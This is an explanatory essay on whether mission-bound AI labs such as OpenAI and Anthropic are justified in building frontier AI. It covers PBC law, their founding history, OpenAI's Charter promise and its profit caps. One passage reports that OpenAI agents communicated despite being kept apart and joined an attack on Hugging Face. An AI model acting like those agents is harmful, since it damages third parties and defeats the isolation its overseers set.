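# Non-profit and mission-bound AI labs: is their claim to a special mission justified when they do the same work as commercial rivals?

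## What makes an AI lab non-profit, capped-profit or a public benefit corporation?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Unlike most companies, both have written a public purpose into their legal structure. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said something similar on 19 November 2026, recalling the founders' belief that the most powerful technology of the time "should be built for the benefit of humankind". The occasion was Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Both labs sell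 chatbots, coding tools and access to their models in the same market as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which have no comparable commitment in their legal form. Because all five compete for the same customers and chips, it is not obvious what the commitment changes.

The legal effect of a lab's mission depends on the lab's legal form, and OpenAI has used three. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 the non-profit set up a capped-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. Anthropic is also a PBC. The forms differ in who owns the organisation, who appoints its directors, whom those directors must serve and where any surplus goes.

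All three structures can be compared with a conventional company. Its shareholders own it, elect its directors and benefit from its profits, whether the board pays these out as dividends or reinvests them to raise the share price. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026). Directors still have considerable discretion, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess those who are informed and have no personal stake in a decision. A board that delays a product on safety grounds, for example, can usually argue that a scandal would have cost the shareholders more. The rule constrains directors most when somebody is buying control of the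 company, because the directors must then seek the best price.

### The non-profit and the ban on distributing surpluses

A non-profit can charge for its products, pay good salaries and end the year with a surplus. It must spend that surplus on its stated purpose and cannot distribute it to insiders. It has no owners, since nobody holds shares that carry a claim on the money. It also has no shareholders to elect the board, and in many non-profits the sitting directors choose their successors. The directors owe their duties to the organisation and its purpose.

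In 1980, the law and economics scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation of why people trust organisations under this ban. He called the problem contract failure, which arises when people pay for a service whose quality they cannot check. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of nursing care and a donation for famine relief abroad. The donor never sees whether the food arrived. A for-profit company could deliver less than it promised and let its owners keep the difference, so a wary donor would not give to it. The managers of a non-profit cannot pocket the difference, so they have less reason to cheat and the donor has some grounds to trust them without checking.

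The argument seems to fit AI well. Users can tell whether a model writes decent code, but not how long the lab spent checking whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, or what the checks found.

Hansmann's argument fits AI labs imperfectly, though. A donor who has doubts can keep her money, but many of the people a dangerous model would harm have never bought anything from the lab, so they have no business to withdraw. The ban on distributing profits also removes only one temptation to cut corners. The prospect of being first to a discovery, or of running the most talked-about company in the world, can tempt people too.

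*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. It rejects the comparison at the centre of Hansmann's theory, between what non-profit and for-profit managers would each gain personally by cheating. The criticism has some merit, because a manager tempted to cheat weighs the gain against the risk of discovery, and a modest gain may be enough when nobody is watching. The ban on distributing profits is still a useful reason to expect less of one common motive for cheating, but it falls well short of guaranteeing honesty.

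The ban on distributing profits to insiders also doesn't determine how fast a non-profit must spend its money. The original OpenAI non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, held interests in the operating company worth about $167 billion at the end of that year and made about $41 million in grants during it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that this makes it the largest charity in the United States. Comparing the two sums is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months. But a charity with a fortune in one company's stock has its own reason to want the price to rise, even if no insider can receive the profits.

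### The capped-profit company

"Capped-profit" refers to a term in a company's deal with its investors, not a legal category of company. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's business as a for-profit limited liability company that had been under the non-profit since 2019. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Investors and employees had claims on the profits, but the non-profit's board controlled the company and was supposed to use that control for the mission.

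In Hansmann's terms, the profit cap banned the distribution of profits only above a threshold. Below that threshold, the people who funded and staffed the business had the same reason to want profits as investors and employees at any other company.

OpenAI removed the cap on returns in its October 2025 recapitalisation by exchanging capped interests for ordinary shares. Microsoft, venture-capital firms, employees and the Foundation now hold shares that grow in proportion to the company's value, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

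### The public benefit corporation and its balancing duty

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose shareholders own it and share in its profits, as in any other company. They also elect the directors, unless the charter gives that power to someone else. Because a PBC can distribute profits to its shareholders, Hansmann's reason for trusting non-profits does not apply to it. Any assurance the form offers must come from the directors' duties, which the Delaware Code sets out in its *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

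Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any category of people, entities, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Artistic, religious and scientific effects all qualify. Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. According to the summary of the prospectus in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

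The statute does not rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. On its web page *Our structure*, OpenAI describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". That is somewhat stronger than section 365, under which the mission is one of the things a board has to weigh. In May 2025 the company said that a PBC "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", which is closer to the law.

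Section 365 also gives directors a safe harbour. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not alone create a conflict, which matters at a lab whose directors may own much of its stock. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, that failure alone does not count as bad faith under the rules that let companies shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs, unless the charter provides otherwise.

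The board's duty to consider the mission lets directors put it first but does not require them to. Suppose a new model worries the lab's own testers. If the directors hold it back and lose a quarter's revenue, shareholders will struggle to complain, because public safety is one of the interests the board must weigh. If the directors release it because a rival has just shipped something better, they are probably just as safe in court, provided they read the test results and can give a reason that a sensible person might accept. They would be in trouble if they never informed themselves about the mission at all.

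A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. Its debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two existing lenders offered new money in a deal that included an option to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round. The option would raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better one.

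In a conventional company, the Revlon doctrine, from a 1986 case, would have governed the dispute. It requires directors who sell control to seek the best value reasonably available to shareholders, and judges examine closely how they do so. Cook held that a duty to pursue price alone cannot apply to directors who must balance three interests. He dismissed the claims under the safe harbour because the shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price. They had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the public benefit or the other people the deal affected. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) add in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that he read the "sound judgment" test as a bar on corporate waste, which is a very low standard.

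As Cooley points out, MPower won because of a gap in the plaintiffs' complaint, so nobody had to show that the committee had balanced anything. This is a single trial-court ruling about a student lender in distress, and Cook left open whether courts might examine another PBC's sale more strictly. Simmerman and Cooley's lawyers also advise company boards, which like to hear that they have discretion. Even so, the text of section 365 supports their reading.

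Companies can also now drop PBC status more easily. Delaware at first required a supermajority shareholder vote to adopt or drop it, and gave dissenting shareholders the right to sell their shares to the company at a price set by a court. It abolished both rules in 2020. Unless a company's charter sets a higher bar, the balancing duty now depends on the support of whoever holds most of the votes.

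### What the main labs are now

Weil's *Delaware public benefit corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, in industries from banking to consumer products. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual among PBCs because of what they have added to the standard legal structure.

OpenAI's PBC is OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The Foundation, still a separate charity, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them, although the *November update* from the critics at Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation is not alone in having the right to remove them. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. OpenAI also accepted conditions from California's attorney general in a memorandum of 27 October 2025 (the California agreement).

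Anthropic remained a PBC when it listed on Nasdaq. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors, while a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The company expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future and will place 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Fast-growing technology companies commonly pay no dividend, and going without one does not prevent private gain. Investors who paid $83 a share in the offering saw the stock open at $111.50. The co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via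 ‘Founder LLC’* reports, but the PBC form does not require this.

Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported from state records. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 (Gamereactor, *Musk folds xAI into SpaceX in major tech merger*). In May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*), and by July it had become SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

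| Lab | Legal form at the end of 2026 | Who chooses the directors | Who gains from profits | What binds the lab to a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a non-profit | The OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders, including the Foundation | The balancing duty, the Foundation's control and the California agreement |
| Anthropic | PBC with publicly traded shares | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' share dominates the vote on the others | Shareholders | The balancing duty and the Trust's power over the board |
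| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a conventional company | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders | Nothing in its legal form |
| Meta | Conventional company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nothing in its legal form |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, a conventional company | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | SpaceX's shareholders | Nothing in its legal form since it gave up PBC status |

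### Mission, duty and enforcement

Discussions of these labs often fail to distinguish between a stated mission, a legal duty to pursue it, and someone able to enforce that duty. Any company can state a mission. When xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status, it also gave up a legal duty, but Musk could still describe the company's purpose however he liked.

OpenAI and Anthropic do have a legal duty, but it is only a duty to balance the public benefit against other interests, and it is hard to enforce. Under section 365, a PBC's directors owe nothing to a person merely because that person stands to gain from the public benefit in the charter, so humanity, the intended beneficiary at both labs, cannot sue. Shareholders can sue if their combined holding is large enough, but they may do so for reasons other than the mission, as when MPower's shareholders went to court for a better price.

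Outsiders may not even see how a PBC rates its own performance. At least every two years it must produce a statement of the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress and the results. The company owes this statement to its shareholders, and publication is optional unless its charter or bylaws require it. (Since November anyone who can afford one Anthropic share can become entitled to a copy.)

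Unlike the beneficiaries of an ordinary PBC, the Foundation and the Trust can change directors without going to court or proving that anyone breached a duty. How well this enforces the mission depends on whether the people who hold that power are willing to use it, and on how secure their hold on it is.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have no such body above them, but like OpenAI and Anthropic they must obey the general law, which can be expensive. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings.

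## Why did labs with a public mission decide to build frontier AI themselves?

People who fear the consequences of AI can pay for safety research, lobby governments or test models that other companies have built. All of this costs far less than training a frontier model, and a charity could do it without selling anything. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic instead decided to build the technology themselves. They gave their reasons in public announcements, a charter and private emails, many of which were released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The history of that decision begins with Google, which bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

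### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. When they sold it to Google, they asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed but never disclosed who sat on the board. The founders then negotiated for years to get a separate legal structure. Google had just called off the talks when Parmy Olson reported on them in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. She wrote that the founders' ideas had included a legal form used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

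The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a public purpose into their organisations before raising most of their money. DeepMind's founders wanted much the same protection, but they asked for most of it after selling the company. By then Google owned DeepMind and was covering its losses, so the founders had little to bargain with.

### "Someone other than Google"

In 2015 Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project succeeded. The email is reproduced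 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

He gave no reason in that message for expecting a different owner to behave better than Google, but Musk needed little persuading. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 and said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. They also wanted OpenAI to be a "leading" research institution, because they thought it would matter who was ahead when AI approached human ability. They were far from leading the field when they started, and in a tenth-anniversary post for OpenAI (2025), Altman remembered "15 nerds sitting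 around trying to figure out how to make progress".

### Openness, money and control

At first, OpenAI differed from Google most obviously in planning to publish its research. But the founders privately regarded this openness as temporary. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever still favoured sharing everything for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

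Labs have a respectable safety argument for withholding their research, since published methods also help careless developers. But when a lab withholds its research, other people can't use or check it without the lab's permission, and the public benefit depends on the lab's later decisions about who gets access and who gets the money.

The founders' funding plans lasted about a year. OpenAI says its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Work on a system that played the video game Dota had used far more computing power than they expected. That July, Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, but that they could probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic's flotation alone raised more than eight times that sum in 2026.

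Donations on that scale seemed unlikely, so the founders discussed a for-profit company. OpenAI says that everyone, including Musk, agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next phase, and that the talks failed because the others would not give him full control. It also says that it turned down his offer to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI published this account while fighting him in court, so it had a strong incentive to choose emails that supported its case.

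The emails show that the quarrel was about control as well as money. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, warning Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over AGI (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). The founders had set up OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis might end up with such power, and Sutskever saw no sense in creating another possible dictator. He also questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary the following year.

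The founders started the lab because they did not trust Google with AGI, and within two years they did not trust one another with it either. This happened even though they knew each other well and agreed about the danger, and a stranger deciding whether to trust them has much less information.

### The Charter and Anthropic's "calculated bet"

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), contains the clearest early statement of why a safety-minded organisation should build the most capable models. OpenAI argued that to address AGI's effects on society, it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone.

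Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. They applied a similar argument to a field that now included OpenAI. Anthropic has described its position as a "calculated bet". It thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

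Anthropic gave a fuller answer in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay. Its main reason was that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems could not study them. Anthropic also conceded that safety research on large models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It said it had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic said it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

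### The argument for competing

Put together, the founding documents make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
2. Whoever leads its development will have a large say in how it turns out.
3. Useful safety research, and influence over policy, require access to frontier models.
4. A mission-bound developer will act better than the one it displaces.
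5. Therefore a mission-bound developer should compete at the frontier.

**Powerful AI is coming anyway.** This was a reasonable guess in 2015, when Google had DeepMind, a great deal of money and its own commercial reasons to continue. But the argument also depends on when powerful AI would arrive. If a new lab brings the date forward by five years, governments and researchers have five fewer years to prepare. Each lab that acts on the claim also makes it easier to defend, because the others can point to one more rival.

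Altman's 2015 email treated AI as something nobody could prevent, but OpenAI's justification has since changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They are now claiming that people ought to build it, which they need to support with the benefits they expect, such as scientific discoveries and new treatments for disease.

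**Whoever leads will shape the outcome.** Leading labs set precedents. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that fear a "misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", releasing models in stages so that society can adapt to each one.

However, a lab with rivals close behind it has limited ability to set an example, because customers can go elsewhere if it waits six months. A lab that was far ahead could wait, but a lead that large would give it the concentrated power that alarmed the founders. According to Euronews (2026), Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. That principle is appealing, but it fits awkwardly with a plan to do good by building AGI first.

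**Safety and influence require frontier models.** The evidence for this claim is mixed. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They developed this method without a frontier language model, and it became one of the main ways to make language models follow instructions. It also made the models much easier to sell. ChatGPT depended on it, so this safety work sped up the commercial race.

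Other problems do seem to need the latest models. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that around 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Researchers could not have studied this with GPT-2. But Hugging Face would not have suffered this attack if OpenAI had not built and tested the agents. Outsiders can also study many failures without training a model if a lab gives them access, so even if safety researchers need frontier models, they do not necessarily need to own a frontier lab.

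Not For Private Gain, a group that trains no models, is something of a counterexample to the idea that governments listen only to people who build AI. It campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan. According to its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware later obtained changes that met many of its objections. The group cannot prove that its campaign caused those changes, and it still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

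**A mission-bound developer will act better than the one it displaces.** Unlike the earlier premises, this one depends on the lab's legal structure changing its conduct. If powerful AI is inevitable, the leading developer has influence, and research requires frontier models, then any company with a safety team, including Google, has a case for competing. A mission-bound lab has a distinct case only if its commitments lead it to make different decisions when safety is expensive or slows it down.

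Good intentions at the start are not enough, because a lab must raise billions of dollars and keep up with its rivals for years. The founders' emails are weak evidence of whether those intentions last, since they record what people hoped before the commercial pressure began. The labs' later conduct is better evidence, and some of it is unflattering. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). No court has yet tested that allegation. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

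The argument also depends on one lab displacing another, but OpenAI did not displace Google, and Anthropic did not displace OpenAI. All three are still building frontier models.

### Does another lab make things safer or faster?

Critics of the founders' argument say that a new lab adds a competitor, draws in capital and talent, and pushes everyone to move sooner. The best evidence for this is Google's response to ChatGPT. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot called LaMDA that it had not released to the general public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in March 2023 Google opened a chatbot to the public. Google had probably held back as much to protect its reputation and search business as to protect the public. Even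 so, the conventional company was slower to release a chatbot, and it sped up because a mission-bound lab had released one first.

California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, and about half of it went to deals linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report that the Los Angeles Times cites. Some of this money would have gone into AI without them, and Google and Meta can pay for their models out of their own profits. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the best-funded start-ups in history, and they very likely had some effect on the pace of AI development.

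OpenAI has also produced new competitors. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Musk started xAI after falling out with it, and Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. All of them gave some version of the original reason, that they did not trust the existing labs to develop AI safely. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use this argument to justify starting another lab, however many already exist.

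The labs can reply that staying out would not have stopped the race. DeepMind was five years old when OpenAI began, and Google would not have closed it if OpenAI's founders had worked on policy instead. If cautious people refuse to build AI, they leave the decisions to less cautious people. Anthropic can add that it joined a race already under way, so its entry probably changed the pace less than OpenAI's did. But Anthropic soon became one of the strongest competitors, which must have raised the pressure on the others.

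OpenAI now argues, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. This argument has some force if the main danger is one company controlling everything, but if the main danger is haste, competition makes it worse, as OpenAI itself feared when it wrote the Charter.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects trade off. Suppose the existing leader would run a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and a safer newcomer would run 5%. If the newcomer has a one-in-five chance of becoming the leader, its entry cuts the overall risk from 10% to 9%. Now suppose the extra competition makes everyone hurry, which adds two percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The total rises to 11%, so the newcomer's entry has increased the risk even though it is safer than its rival. If the newcomer's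 structure doesn't make it behave any more safely than the existing leader, the total is 12%.

Nobody knows the real figures, and there is no way to test how the last decade would have gone without OpenAI. The evidence that the labs' entry sped up releases is fairly direct, but the benefit depends on better conduct that the labs still have to demonstrate, so the burden of proof is on them.

### The promise to stop competing

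In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

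Dropping out of the race would remove a competitor when the race was most dangerous, and it makes sense only for an organisation that cares more about the outcome than about winning. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as once expressing that priority himself, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A conventional company could hardly promise its shareholders that it would give up when it was closest to winning.

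OpenAI made this promise without saying who would estimate the rival's chances, or who would decide whether the rival was value-aligned. The rival would also have to accept the help. If it were a large company, competition regulators might object to two market leaders working together, even if they had good reasons.

#### Does it still stand?

OpenAI's Charter, including the promise, was still on its website in June 2026. The company's newer statement of principles, which Altman published that April, leaves the promise out. Altman does not withdraw it, though, and he says that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change, so Euronews went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In place of the promise, Altman offers the much looser expectation that there will be "periods" in which OpenAI needs to work with governments and "other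 AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. He does not commit OpenAI to any particular trigger or mention giving up the race.

The promise also has some official backing. As a condition of the 2025 recapitalisation, Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reported that a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

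The stop-and-assist promise was probably stronger before the recapitalisation. During the restructuring, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old capped-profit company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The new company's certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise, so the group believes the promise does not legally bind the company. An attorney general could still argue that a company which ignored the promise was not using the Charter's principles. OpenAI could answer that the word "principles" leaves it room for judgment, and that another of those principles is to stay on the cutting edge.

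In September 2026, eight years after the Charter appeared, outsiders still did not know whether OpenAI had a plan for carrying out the promise. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI that month to confirm in its first annual report that it remains committed to the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

#### Has anyone met the condition?

Not For Private Gain examines OpenAI's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first more closely than most, but it does not claim that any rival has triggered the promise. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it describes itself as safety-focused and builds models that compete with OpenAI's best. Someone who thinks Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years could argue that OpenAI should already be helping it. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close. The Charter refers to a project that comes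 close "before we do" and offers no guidance for two labs that get close at the same time, which is now at least as likely as one lab getting far ahead.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, may have made a claim that means the condition can no longer be met. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he welcomed his audience to "the AGI era" and, when asked about AGI, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he is right and OpenAI got there first, no other project can now come close to AGI before OpenAI does. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) objects that OpenAI's launch materials did not show that Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A promise that depends on a spiritual concept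 is hard to enforce, and OpenAI, which made the promise, has the most to lose from deciding that it is time to keep it.

As of around November 2025, 27 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus collectively gave a 12% chance that OpenAI would invoke the clause to support another lab before 2031.

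## What did OpenAI's profit cap limit, and what replaced it?

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it set a numerical limit on what investors could earn and assigned everything above the limit to the non-profit. This commitment was more specific than its promise to help a rival, which was vague about when it applied.

In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. It also said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. So it designed a hybrid and negotiated a cap in advance with each investor and employee. The non-profit's board controlled payouts, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on them.

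OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would have been worth $5 billion without the cap, the other $4 billion would go to the non-profit. If her stake was worth $900 million, she would keep all of it, 90 times her investment, and the non-profit would get nothing from it.

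TechCrunch gave a similar example at the time and reported worries that the new structure would leave OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups. At nearly any start-up, a cap of 100 times the investment would have no practical effect. But OpenAI was planning for the possibility that it would build AGI, and it said that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world". According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Altman said that OpenAI might capture an almost unimaginable share of all future value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

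If AI can do most of the work people do now, much of the income they earn as wages could go to whoever owns the AI. OpenAI's profit cap was meant to address that problem. The cap would have had no effect if OpenAI had become only a very successful software company, but OpenAI's mission was never mainly about that outcome.

### Lower caps that rose every year

OpenAI expected to cap later investors' returns at lower multiples because those investors would be taking less risk. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft, which became by far the largest investor, was not in the round capped at 100 times, according to Fortune (2019).

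Microsoft's terms became public in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the 2023 agreement gave each investor a "target redemption amount", the sum at which its claim was fully paid. Microsoft's was $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. When Musk's lawyer called this "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that the figure could just as well have been zero or negative. The University of Michigan, which invested $20 million years before ChatGPT, had a target of $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. That is exactly 100 times. (Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue under a separate deal, so the $38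 billion limit that the two companies have since put on those payments is not a profit cap.)

The targets totaled $275 billion. The non-profit's own target was $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, pointed out that the non-profit's target was about 2% of the total, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the non-profit was also entitled to everything left after the targets were paid.

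Another term of the 2023 agreement did more damage to the non-profit's claim. From 2025 the targets were to rise by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid them. That rate would double a target in less than four years. After 15 years, Microsoft's target would have risen from seven times its investment to more than 100 times, even without the inflation adjustment. Schizer noted that the increases came out of the leftover profits meant for the non-profit. If OpenAI's value grew by less than 20% a year, the investors' claims would grow faster than the company.

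Journalists reported the annual increase in 2023, but according to the forum post, OpenAI had not acknowledged it. So for years the public knew about a fixed cap of 100 times, while the investors who had put in most of the money had a lower cap that kept rising.

### The exchange of October 2025

The recapitalisation converted all these claims into ordinary shares. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion, and Microsoft's slightly larger stake about $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025).

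Microsoft's shares were therefore already worth more than its old target, which would have been about $110 billion after one increase of 20%. This suggests the cap had begun to matter by the time OpenAI removed it. But the $500 billion valuation came partly from investors who expected OpenAI to remove the caps, so the company might have been worth less with them in place.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to get more shares later. According to OpenAI's page about the new structure, the Foundation gets these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level. OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the formula. Slashdot reports that the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 listed $26.8 billion of rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant. If so, the warrant was worth about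 a fifth as much as the shares the Foundation already held.

The warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that would make the company worth $5 trillion. But OpenAI keeps selling shares to raise money, and each sale increases the total value the company must reach. If it sells enough to reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to 20%, there will be 30% more shares, and the company will have to be worth $6.5 trillion for the warrant to pay.

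### What the non-profit would get under each set of terms

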